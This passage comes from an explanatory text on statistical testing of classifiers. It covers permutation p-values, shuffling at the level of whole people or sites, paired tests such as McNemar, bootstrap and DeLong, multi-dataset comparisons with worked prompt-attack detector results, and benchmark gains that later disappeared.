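4. Do steps 2 and 3 $m$ times. The $m$ scores form the null distribution, the spread of scores to expect if inputs and labels were unrelated.
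5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as well as the real labels, call that number $b$, and compute

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The p-value is the probability of getting a score at least this good if inputs and labels were unrelated. By convention, researchers call a result significant if $p$ is at most 0.05, so about one in twenty tests of useless models will wrongly count as significant.

The 1 in the formula counts the real labelling. If inputs and labels are unrelated, the real labelling is one more random labelling, so the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ scores. Leaving out the 1 makes the test too lenient. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, $b/m$ passes when $b$ is 0 or 1, which happens by luck in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5% of the time. With the 1 included, only $b = 0$ passes, which happens by luck 4.8% of the time.

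Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that most published permutation p-values are too low by about $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of shuffles, and that many software packages can return a p-value of exactly zero. A test that uses every possible labelling can never give zero, because the real labelling is one of them and always matches its own score. Zeros are most harmful when researchers run thousands of tests and multiply each p-value to correct for the number of tests, because the corrected value is still zero. According to Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, the formula with the added 1 is exact when the shuffles all differ from each other and from the real labelling. With independent random shuffles, it gives p-values that are very slightly too high, which makes false positives slightly less likely.

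The p-value is an estimate, because the test uses a sample of all possible shuffles. With $m$ shuffles, its standard error is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. Near $p = 0.05$, this is 0.022 with 99 shuffles, 0.007 with 999 and 0.002 with 9,999. The lowest p-value the test can return is $1/(m+1)$.

### Eight cases, counted in full

With few cases, a researcher can test every possible labelling instead of sampling. Suppose a model ranks four positives above four negatives. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight cases are positive, and only one gives a perfect ranking, so $p = 1/70 \approx 0.014$. This calculation doesn't need the 1 that is added when sampling, because the 70 labellings already include the real one.

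| Positive-negative pairs in the right order | AUROC | Labellings at least this good | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.00 | 1 of 70 | 0.014 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.94 | 2 of 70 | 0.029 |
| 14 of 16 | 0.88 | 4 of 70 | 0.057 |
| 13 of 16 | 0.81 | 7 of 70 | 0.10 |
| 12 of 16 | 0.75 | 12 of 70 | 0.17 |

An AUROC of 0.88 is therefore not significant on eight cases. With three positives and two negatives there are only ten labellings, so even a perfect ranking gives $p = 0.1$. The spam filter's AUROC of 0.75 is not significant either, because 27 of the 210 ways to place four spam emails among ten give an AUROC at least that high, so $p = 0.13$.

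### Which labels to shuffle, and when

In a cross-dataset test, the model is finished before anyone uses the target's labels, so the simplest null distribution comes from keeping the model fixed and shuffling only those labels. This needs no retraining, and a thousand shuffles take seconds. A low p-value means that the model's scores are related to this target's labels beyond the luck of which examples it contains.

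Alternatively, researchers can shuffle the labels before training and rerun the whole pipeline after each shuffle, which shows what scores the procedure would produce from meaningless labels. They need this version for cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out, because there the labels affect the models as well as the scoring.

The equivalent test for a cross-dataset score is to shuffle the source's labels, retrain, and score each retrained model on the real target. The spread of scores can be much wider, because a probe trained on meaningless labels still has a direction, and that direction may happen to separate the target's classes. With as few effective dimensions as Cho and colleagues estimated, the cosine between the probe's direction and the best one is typically about ±0.3. If the best possible AUROC on the target is 0.95, about a third of such probes would score above 0.70 or below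 0.30, however large the target dataset is.

A transferred probe that scores 0.65 on 1,000 balanced examples easily passes a permutation test that shuffles the target's labels, because random rankings score between 0.46 and 0.54. A similar score would recur on new examples from that target. But a probe trained on nonsense might often do as well, so the score is weak evidence that the source taught the probe anything about the task.

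Rerunning a pipeline a thousand times takes a lot of computing time for large networks. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, tested models that classify bacteria from microscope images. They cut the time for one test from almost eleven hours to under half an hour by computing the image features once, with a network pretrained without labels, and retraining only a small classifier after each shuffle. The quick version therefore tests a different classifier from the slow one, and its accuracy with the real labels was 72%, compared with 80% for the slow version.

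### Tuning belongs inside the shuffle

In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) applied the full version to two public depression datasets. Depresjon has wrist-movement recordings from 23 patients and 32 healthy people. StudentLife has smartphone data from 38 students, 7 of whom scored above a cutoff on a depression questionnaire. Alve divided the recordings into seven-day windows, averaged the model's outputs for each person, and computed one AUROC over people.

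| | Depresjon | StudentLife |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC with the real labels | 0.928 | 0.636 |
| Shuffles that scored at least as well | 0 of 201 | 9 of 57 |
| $p$ | 1/202 = 0.005 | 10/58 = 0.172 |
| Standard deviation of the shuffled scores | 0.105 | 0.150 |
| Standard deviation of random rankings, by the formula | 0.080 | 0.122 |

The last two rows show why retraining matters. The shuffled scores vary about a quarter to a third more than random rankings of the same people would, so the formula alone would make both results look more significant than they are. In StudentLife, one set of shuffled labels produced a score of 0.908.

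Five of the Depresjon patients were in hospital, and ward routine could have affected their movements. Alve removed them, reran everything with new shuffles, and got an AUROC of 0.927 with $p = 0.009$.

Any step that uses the labels has to be repeated for each shuffle, including some that are easy to overlook, such as building the cross-validation folds. Alve first kept the folds fixed. They balanced the real labels but not the shuffled ones, and the shuffled scores averaged 0.47. After Alve rebuilt the folds for each shuffle, the average was close to 0.5.

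The choice of model is another such step. Alve simulated 25 studies of 40 people with no real effect, in which the analyst picked the best of eight pipelines. Shuffling only after that choice gave a significant result in 6 studies (24%), while repeating the choice after each shuffle gave a significant result in 1 (4%). These rates are rough because there were only 25 studies, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would give six or more significant results in only about one of every 800 sets of 25 studies.

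On Depresjon, Alve compared the two methods on 23 paired shuffles and reports that repeating the model choice raised the average shuffled score by 0.044, although the printed averages, 0.502 and 0.564, differ by 0.062. The p-value was 0.042 with both methods, the lowest possible with 23 shuffles, because no shuffled score came near the real score of 0.928. The rise is odd, because choosing a model using only training data shouldn't raise the average score on meaningless labels. Alve suggests that different kinds of model may have been chosen in different folds, and their outputs pooled despite being on different scales. If so, the test is still fair, because the flaw affects the real and shuffled scores alike.

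### Shuffle whole people, not single recordings

A permutation test assumes exchangeability, which means that if inputs and labels are unrelated, every shuffled labelling was as likely as the real one. Shuffling labels between individual recordings breaks this assumption when each person has many recordings but only one label. It can label half of a patient's recordings "depressed" and the other half "healthy", which would never happen in a real dataset. The unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one independent observation, is therefore the person.

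In Alve's simulations, tests that counted every window as independent found a significant result in 70–80% of studies with no effect. Adding people didn't lower this rate, because each new person also added more windows. Permutation tests that shuffled whole people found a significant result in 2.5–10% of such studies.

The difference can also be large in real data. In *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* (2018), Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from brain waves whether someone was looking at a face or a house. Ten people saw faces and ten others saw houses, and accuracy was 82.4%. When they reassigned whole people to two made-up classes, each with five people who saw faces and five who saw houses, accuracy still averaged 78.5%. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise people, which is enough to sort them into any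 two groups. The real score was still just significant, with $p$ about 0.045, but only about 4 of its 32 points above chance came from the difference between faces and houses.

Wadduwage and colleagues faced the same problem when they classified spectra of *Staphylococcus aureus* strains as resistant or susceptible to the antibiotic methicillin. One model was right 80.2% of the time, but 8 of the 10 possible ways to label two strains resistant and three susceptible gave a score at least as high, so $p = 0.8$. The 80.2% is therefore no evidence that the spectra carry a sign of resistance. But their conclusion that the spectra carry no such sign goes too far, because with only ten labellings even a perfect model could not have got $p$ below 0.1.

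Researchers should shuffle labels within each site, hospital or dataset that contains both labels. If a site contains only one label, the shuffle has to relabel the whole site, giving all its examples the same label. The eleven single-class collections in Fomin's benchmark allow 462 ways to assign the labels, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.002. That is enough for a test, but the collections provide far fewer independent observations than the number of prompts suggests.

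### Why the coin-flip formula misleads

A binomial test is easier because it skips the shuffling and compares an accuracy with the coin-flip ranges above. It is valid for a fixed model on independent test examples. For 200 balanced cases, accuracy has to exceed 56% to be significant in a one-sided test, according to *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*.

Cross-validated answers, unlike coin flips, depend on one another, because the models share most of their training data and each example helps train the models tested on the others. Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, classified random data 10,000 times for each of several designs, with 30 to 100 examples. A correct test at the 5% level should have flagged 5% of the results as significant.

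| Cross-validation scheme | Flagged by the binomial test | Flagged by the permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one example out | 8–10% | 4% |
| Ten folds, repeated ten times | 7% | 5% |
| Five folds, repeated ten times | 4–5% | 5% |
| Two folds, repeated ten times | 0–1% | 5% |

The binomial test is too lenient at the top of the table and too strict at the bottom, because averaging over many different splits narrows the spread of the scores. But Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, found that counting every repeat as a new set of coin flips greatly overstates significance.

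The choice of test can affect a diagnosis. Noirhomme and colleagues reanalysed a study of 16 patients with severe brain damage, in which a classifier read answers to questions from their brain waves, since a patient who can answer is conscious. Three patients scored 50%, 50% and 57%, where chance was 25%, and the binomial test called all three scores significant. The permutation test gave p-values of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.03, so only one was significant. Even that one could be luck, because with 16 patients there is a better than even chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck alone.

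In *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) found that on small datasets with weak effects, cross-validated accuracies have a long tail below chance, while the most common accuracy is above chance. Standard tests that expect a symmetric distribution also go wrong in this case, so the researchers recommend reporting p-values from shuffling. Jo Etzel (2016), in a blog post about the paper, agrees with that advice but suspects that the oddly shaped null distributions come from the way the researchers shuffled.

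### Scores that may fall below chance

The p-value in the formula is one-sided because it counts only shuffles that scored at least as high as the real labels. That suits a researcher who wants to know whether a detector works and counts any score below chance as a failure. But scores below chance can have real causes, such as a learned direction that points the wrong way on the target dataset. A truth probe that scores 0.28 on a large test gets a one-sided p-value near 1, so a reader could mistake a reversed probe for a useless one.

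A two-sided test also counts the shuffles that scored at least as low as the real labels. The researcher calculates the p-value on each side and doubles the smaller one. With eight examples, a perfectly reversed ranking gets $2/70 = 0.029$. Someone who picks the direction after seeing the score and skips the doubling has a false-alarm rate of 10% instead of 5%.

The choice of shuffles can matter, as in the counterbalanced experiment by Görgen and colleagues where a classifier got 0%. Conditions A and B can be swapped or left alone in each of the four runs, which gives 16 labellings. Six of these give 0%, so the chance of a score that low is 6/16, which is not significant.

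But suppose ten people take part with the same design and all score 0%. Under these shuffles, the chance of that is about 1 in 18,000, so a researcher would report a strong reversed effect that doesn't exist. The exchangeability assumption is wrong here because the researcher always assigned two runs to each order, so only the six balanced labellings could have occurred. All six give 0%, so the correct p-value is 1.

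### What a low p-value leaves open

The p-value depends on both the score and the number of test cases. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, trained classifiers to tell people with Alzheimer's-type dementia from healthy people by the thickness of the brain's cortex. Accuracy was about 70% with 10, 20 or 40 test cases, but the p-values were 0.17, 0.05 and 0.007 respectively. On 10,000 balanced cases, even 51% accuracy is significant, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, found that shuffling labels gave very low p-values even where the link between inputs and labels was weak. A useful model therefore needs a low p-value, but the score shows whether it is useful.

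Ojala and Garriga also describe a more demanding test, which keeps the labels and shuffles each feature separately within each class. This preserves each feature's individual relationship to the label but breaks the links between features. If the classifier does better on the real data than on the shuffled data, it uses combinations of features. The cow model would not pass, because its shape and grass numbers are already independent within each class. A flexible classifier would pass on the four corners of a square, given enough examples at each corner, because neither coordinate predicts the class alone.

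Neither test detects a shortcut, because a shortcut does predict the label in its own dataset. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the shortcut and the real cause, so a model that relies on either one scores higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones. The cough models that partly recognised a person's country would pass both tests.

Shuffling labels only within each site checks for shortcuts that identify the site. For example, the model that reached a pooled AUROC of 0.90 just by telling dataset A (90% positive) from dataset B (90% negative) looks highly significant when labels are shuffled across both datasets, because the shuffled scores are near 0.5. If the researcher shuffles within each dataset instead, the shares of positives stay the same, every shuffle scores exactly 0.90, and the p-value is 1. Shuffling within each recording device checks for device shortcuts in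 the same way. This test can't detect shortcuts that vary within a site, such as grass behind cows, or shortcuts tied to sites or devices that nobody recorded.

A high p-value doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. Alve argues that the StudentLife result is a true negative, not an inconclusive result, because 57 shuffles could have given a p-value as low as 0.017. But that limit doesn't measure the test's power to detect an effect. The shuffled scores averaged 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so a model needed an AUROC of roughly 0.73 to be significant. A model with a true AUROC of 0.70 would miss that more often than not. The 95% interval for the real score ran from 0.39 to 0.86, which includes both useless and very good models.

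The test also can't correct for choices that aren't repeated for each shuffle. If a researcher tried several analyses and dropped the ones that failed, the shuffles don't include that search. Alve recommends fixing the analysis in advance or using untouched data.

### Is accuracy the right thing to test?

Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017) argue in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* that accuracy is a poor score for a permutation test because it misses too many real differences. One reason is that accuracy changes in coarse steps. With 10 balanced cases, 8 correct answers give a one-sided p-value of 0.055 and 9 give 0.011, so a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of only 1.1%. Another reason is that holding out test data leaves less data for finding the difference.

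One study compared classifier accuracy with tests that directly measure the distance between the class averages. In one comparison, it used brain scans from about 200 people who had listened to voices and other sounds, and looked for regions that responded differently to the two. With the same shuffles and the same limit on false discoveries, the direct test found 1,232 regions and classifier accuracy found 441. Both methods found 399 of the same regions.

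This is a strong argument against training a classifier if a researcher only wants to know whether two groups differ. But Rosenblatt and colleagues accept that no other test can replace accuracy for finding out whether a particular predictor works, as in medical diagnosis. Researchers nearly always use cross-dataset testing for that purpose. A direct test could show that honest and deceptive replies differ in the target's activations without showing that a probe trained on another dataset can tell them apart.

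Part of the objection still applies, because a finer score is more likely to reveal the same model's ability. On 20 positives and 20 negatives, accuracy can take 41 values and AUROC can take 401. A badly placed threshold also doesn't affect AUROC.

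## How can one tell whether an improvement is real?

A claim that one model is better than another needs a test of the difference between them. Researchers often run a permutation test against chance on each model instead, and conclude that the new one is better because it's significantly better than chance and the old one isn't, even though the difference between the two may not be significant. Suppose detector A is right on 60 of 100 balanced prompts and detector B on 57. The one-sided p-values are 0.028 and 0.097, so only A passes at the 5% level. But if there are 25 prompts that only one of them gets right, 14 for A and 11 for B, a test of the difference gives p = 0.69.

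A low p-value against chance doesn't show that a classifier is good. In *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López (2017) ran 2,331 experiments with eight kinds of classifier, and 182 of them gave a significant result with an F-score below 0.5.

### Testing the difference

The paired permutation test works on the difference directly. It needs both models' outputs on the same examples.

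1. Score both models and record the difference.
2. For each example, flip a coin, and on heads swap the two models' outputs.
3. Score the two mixed sets of outputs and record the new difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and compute the p-value as in the test against chance, counting every difference at least as large as the real one in either direction.

A permutation test randomly swaps the two models' outputs on some of the examples and recomputes the difference in score, many times over. If the models are interchangeable, the real difference should look like the shuffled ones. With AUROC, it is best to convert each model's outputs to ranks first. Otherwise, if one model's outputs run from 0 to 0.1 and the other's from 0.9 to 1, the swapped sets mix two scales and rank the examples badly. This widens the spread of the shuffled differences and can hide a real gain.

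When the metric is accuracy, swapping the two models' predictions on an example changes the difference between their scores only if exactly one model is right. McNemar's test therefore uses only those examples. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that is right on such an example, so the p-value can be computed from the binomial distribution without shuffling.

Suppose an old spam filter classifies 900 of 1,000 emails correctly and a new one classifies 920 of the same emails correctly. The p-value for this difference depends on how often the two filters disagree.

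| Only the new filter is right | Only the old filter is right | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0.013 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.057 |
| 92 | 72 | 0.14 |

The last row is what to expect if the two filters' errors were unrelated. An unpaired test, which treats the scores as if they came from different emails, gives about 0.12 in all three cases. It ignores the fact that two filters usually fail on the same difficult emails. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for the standard error of the difference between models A and B:

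$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same questions. Since $r$ is nearly always positive, pairing the scores makes the comparison more precise without requiring more questions.

The bootstrap produces an interval instead of a p-value. The researcher draws examples from the test set with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, computes the difference between the two models' scores on it, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval, and the gain is significant if the interval excludes zero. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues used this method for the PASCAL image-recognition contest in *Assessing the Significance of Performance Differences on the PASCAL VOC Challenges* (2013). They explain that computing a separate interval for each model can mislead,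 because the two intervals can overlap even if one model wins on every sample. This happens because some samples are harder than others, so both scores rise and fall together.

DeLong's method gives the standard error of the difference between two models' AUROCs. For each positive, it computes the share of negatives that a model ranks below it, and for each negative, the share of positives ranked above it. The model's AUROC is the average of these shares. The method calculates the standard error from how much the shares vary and how closely the two models' shares agree.

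| Method | Suits | Watch out for |
|---|---|---|
| Paired permutation | Any metric, including on small test sets | Gives a p-value but no interval |
| McNemar | Accuracy at fixed thresholds | Doesn't apply to rankings |
| Bootstrap | Any metric, when the size of the gain matters | Unreliable with few examples, especially few positives |
| DeLong | AUROC on large test sets | Relies on a large-sample approximation |

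All four, used this way, treat the two models as fixed and the examples as independent. They estimate how the comparison would turn out on more examples like these.

### Seventeen datasets or 105,000 prompts?

Researchers who test across datasets often want to answer a different question. Fomin compared three detectors of malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, testing each on datasets left out of training. The first is a linear probe on raw activations. The second is a linear probe on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. The third is a small neural network. The table gives their accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

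| Left-out dataset | Prompts | Raw probe | SAE probe | Small network | Raw minus SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 15,000 | 63.1 | 26.1 | 60.1 | +37.0 |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 79.4 | 65.2 | 84.4 | +14.2 |
| Yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 55.8 | 41.9 | 45.6 | +13.9 |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 71.4 | 58.4 | 45.8 | +13.0 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 42.8 | 36.2 | 44.8 | +6.6 |
| 10k Prompts | 9,924 | 92.4 | 89.1 | 92.4 | +3.3 |
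| Qualifire | 5,000 | 77.8 | 76.5 | 77.8 | +1.3 |
| SafeGuard | 8,236 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 97.4 | +1.0 |
| Dolly | 10,000 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| OpenOrca | 9,997 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 | −0.3 |
| SoftAge | 1,001 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 96.4 | −0.5 |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −1.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 79.6 | −2.1 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 90.8 | 92.9 | 97.1 | −2.1 |
| Deepset | 546 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 78.4 | −2.9 |
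| Enron | 10,000 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 81.1 | −3.1 |
| Jayavibhav | 10,000 | 69.1 | 76.6 | 75.6 | −7.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.912 for the raw probe (95% DeLong interval 0.911 to 0.915) and 0.838 for the SAE probe (0.836 to 0.841). The intervals are far apart, but the raw probe does better on only 8 of the 17 datasets.

One can test the gain with datasets as the units by swapping the two probes' scores on whole datasets, which flips the sign of the difference in the last column. The 17 differences have $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ possible sign patterns, few enough to check all of them. The real differences average 4.1 points in favour of the raw probe. Of these patterns, 14,472 give an average at least that large in either direction, so $p = 14{,}472/131{,}072 = 0.11$.

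The change of metric doesn't explain the disagreement. With all prompts pooled, the accuracies are 81.8% and 74.5%, a gap of about 40 standard errors even without pairing. But about 5 of those 7 points come from one dataset, BIPIA, a collection of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. Without BIPIA, the average gain per dataset falls to 2.1 points and the p-value rises to 0.22.

Both results are correct. The prompt-level test measures whether the raw probe would do better again on new prompts from the same 17 collections in the same proportions, and it almost certainly would. The dataset-level test measures whether the raw probe tends to do better on collections of this kind, which matters to a developer whose users will send prompts from outside these collections. The evidence for that is weak. The dataset-level test also assumes that the 17 collections are like independent draws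 from the collections a developer might meet. They are only the ones that were public, and some share a style of attack, so the evidence is probably even weaker than the test suggests.

One can also check whether an improvement holds across language models. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe beat the raw probe, classifying 76.2% of all prompts correctly against 68.3%. On Llama-3.3-70B, with probes at layer 50, the result depends on the weighting. The raw probe was ahead over all prompts (83.0% against 81.2%) and on 10 of 17 datasets, but the SAE probe was 2.7 points ahead when every dataset counted equally. That lead came from InjecAgent, where the raw probe caught 28.7% of the attacks and the SAE probe caught all of them. A result from one model is therefore not enough to conclude that raw activations are better.

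### How many datasets are enough?

The sign-flipping test can prove little with only a few datasets. Its strongest possible result is that one method wins on every dataset. The only equally extreme result is that the other method wins on every dataset, so with $K$ datasets the smallest two-sided p-value is $2/2^K$. The sign test counts only wins and ignores their size, which makes it easy to calculate how many wins are needed for significance.

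| Datasets | Smallest possible $p$ | Wins needed for $p < 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | Impossible |
| 5 | 0.063 | Impossible |
| 6 | 0.031 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 9 |
| 17 | 0.00002 | 13 |

With five datasets, therefore, a method can win on all of them and still not reach 0.05. A one-sided test could reach 0.031, but it is fair only if the researcher chose the direction beforehand and would have treated a loss on all five as no result. A t-test on the five differences can give a much smaller p-value because it assumes the differences follow a bell curve. Five differences are too few to confirm that, and differences like the 37 points on BIPIA are a reason to doubt it.

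Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gain of a given size. Miller's formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference $\delta$, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores from one question to the next. In Miller's example, $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and $\delta$ is 3 points, which gives 969 questions. (The example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models, for which $\omega^2$ should be 1/12 and the answer 727.) The coding benchmark HumanEval has 164 questions, so on the same assumptions it can only reliably detect differences of about 7 points. Dallas Card and colleagues found in 2020 that many standard language test sets were too small for the gains that papers claimed on them.

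The same formula gives the number of datasets needed. The 17 differences between the raw and SAE probes have a standard deviation of 10.6 points, so detecting a true gain of 4.1 points would take about 50 datasets. Adding more prompts per dataset would hardly help, because nearly all the variation is between datasets. Few fields have 50 datasets for one task, so it will often be impossible to confirm modest gains across datasets.

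Failing to prove a gain doesn't prove that two methods perform equally well. The 95% t-test interval for the raw probe's average gain runs from about −1 to +10 points, so a large advantage remains possible. To show that two methods are equivalent, a researcher has to fix a margin in advance, say 2 points, and show that the whole interval lies inside it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this when looking for changes in a model's behaviour. It also checks the whole procedure by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference.

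### Questions that come in groups, and runs that vary

The unit of analysis also matters within a single benchmark. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same arithmetic problems translated into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will get several questions wrong. Computing the standard error from whole groups of questions, called clusters, accounts for these related errors. For some Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM.

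Miller also gives a made-up comparison in which model Dreadnought beats model Galleon by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, but loses by 2.5 on MATH. After pairing the models' scores by question and clustering the MGSM questions, only the MATH difference is statistically significant, so the evidence favours Galleon even though it wins on only one benchmark.

*A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a test meant to flag 5% of useless changes as significant would flag between 24% and 43% of them.

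Another source of error is that a language model usually picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, points out that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8. He warns against removing the randomness by making the model always choose its most likely word, because that changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

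Trained networks also vary from one training run to the next, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. (Fomin's linear probes don't, since their training procedure gives the same result every time.) On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photos from four camera locations, Yu and colleagues report that retraining the whole network gave an accuracy of 38.4 ± 5.7 at one new location and 54.8 ± 5.9 at another. A 2-point gain from a single run there would not show a real improvement.

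A paired test on examples compares two particular trained models, so it can't show whether the difference would persist if both were retrained. If the claim is about the training method, the test has to treat each training run as one observation. With three runs of each method, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 2/20 = 0.1. With four runs of each, the minimum is 2/70 ≈ 0.029. For a claim about methods across datasets, the runs should be averaged within each dataset before the test, since ten runs on one dataset are still evidence about only one dataset.

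### Many methods, many cells

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a lucky result. Suppose researchers compare a new training method with an old one in the 30 off-diagonal cells of a six-by-six train-test matrix. If the methods are equally good, a test at the 5% level will flag 1.5 cells on average. If the cells were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%. When a paper highlights two or three cells with "significant" gains, those gains may therefore be due to chance alone.

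The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.05/30 = 0.0017. Holm's version is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. But the cells of a matrix aren't independent, because cells in the same row use the same trained models and cells in the same column use the same test examples. A permutation test can take this into account. In each shuffle, the researcher swaps the two methods' outputs for randomly chosen test examples, making the same swaps in every cell of a column, and records only the largest difference anywhere in the matrix. A cell is significant if its real difference exceeds 95% of those maxima. It is better still to choose one summary beforehand, such as the average gain over all 30 cells, and test only that.

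Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six open language models on the same 1,497 questions from 14 subjects, which gives 15 pairs of models to compare. The study found that claims about the models' ranking held up only after accounting for both the number of comparisons and the pairing of scores by question. It used a mixed model, a regression that treats questions, or groups of questions, as random draws. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, also recommend mixed models, partly because they estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source.

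For several methods on several datasets, the standard reference is Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. For two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which flips signs like the test above but replaces each difference with its rank by size, so one extreme dataset can't dominate. On Fomin's raw and SAE probes it gives a p-value of about 0.4. For more methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the methods on each dataset, averages the ranks, and asks whether the averages differ more than random ranks would. If they do, a follow-up test finds which pairs differ. In one such test, Nemenyi's, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than

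$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

for $k$ methods on $N$ datasets, where $q$ comes from a table and grows with $k$.

Fomin's three detectors show how much this can change the picture.

| | Raw probe | SAE probe | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.912 | 0.838 | 0.841 |
| Average accuracy over datasets | 80.6 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.24 | 2.12 | 1.65 |

The raw probe has by far the best AUROC but the worst average rank, because it wins by a lot on a few large collections and loses by a little on many others. The small network has the best average rank, but the differences in rank are not significant. The Friedman test gives p = 0.17, and the largest gap between average ranks is 0.59, below the critical difference of 0.80 for three methods on 17 datasets.

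Ranks ignore the size of a loss, so losing by 0.2 points on Dolly counts as much as losing by 20. A developer who cares about the size of the failures should look at the differences in scores. The critical difference also grows quickly with the number of methods. For ten methods on five datasets, it is 6.1 ranks, when the largest possible difference is 9. García and Herrera (2008) describe more powerful procedures for comparing every pair of methods.

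As Torralba and Efros note, the organisers of the PASCAL contest ran the Friedman and Nemenyi tests on the 2010 entries and found no significant difference between the top eight. By 2012 they had switched to the paired bootstrap over images. In classification, one entry was significantly better than all the others in every case but one. Its narrowest lead was on potted plants, at 58.0 to 56.1. In detection, two entries often shared first place, and in segmentation three or four often did. The bootstrap tests whether an entry would win again on new photos of the same kind, not on photos from elsewhere.

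### Gains that disappeared

An unfair comparison can produce a highly significant gain, because significance tests use only the resulting scores. The best-known example is in domain generalisation, the study of how to train on several datasets so that a model works on new ones. By 2020 researchers had proposed many specialised methods, each with reported gains over ordinary training. But the papers used different networks and data splits, and it was often unclear whether they had tuned on the test data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, which tests every method with the same procedure. Ordinary training, implemented and tuned with the same care, did about as well as the specialised methods.

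Unequal tuning can make a method look better than it is. Suppose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, and researchers report the best of 20 settings of their own method but run the baseline only once. The best of 20 random draws is on average 1.9 points above the mean, so the new method will seem almost 2 points better even if it has no real advantage. DomainBed's standard protocol tunes every method equally, with 20 random settings and three runs of each, for a total of 60 trained models per test.

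Later work found faults in this comparison too. Every method starts from pretrained weights, and when Yu and colleagues replaced weights learned from ImageNet's labels with weights learned from images alone, the ranking of the methods changed. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of household and office objects in four styles, retraining only the last layer beat retraining the whole network by 2.4 points with the weights learned from labels, but lost by 13.9 points with one version of the weights learned from images alone. A gain found with one set of pretrained weights may therefore not appear with another.

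VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images, is a more extreme example. It splits an existing dataset so that the usual answer to each type of question differs between training and testing. If most questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "yes" in training, most have the answer "no" in testing. A model should therefore fail if it guesses from the wording of the question instead of using the image.

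*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) showed that a guesser can do very well on it without seeing the image. The guesser identifies the type of question from the first few words and draws an answer at random, giving each answer a probability inversely proportional to its frequency in training. The table compares the guesser's accuracy with that of an ordinary trained network, and with that of the same network when it is not allowed to give its top answer. The last column gives accuracy on questions held out from the training data.

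| | Yes/no, test | Numbers, test | Other questions, test | Yes/no, held-out training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of nine published methods in each column | 72.8 | 31.1 | 47.2 | |
| Ordinary network | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 79.5 |
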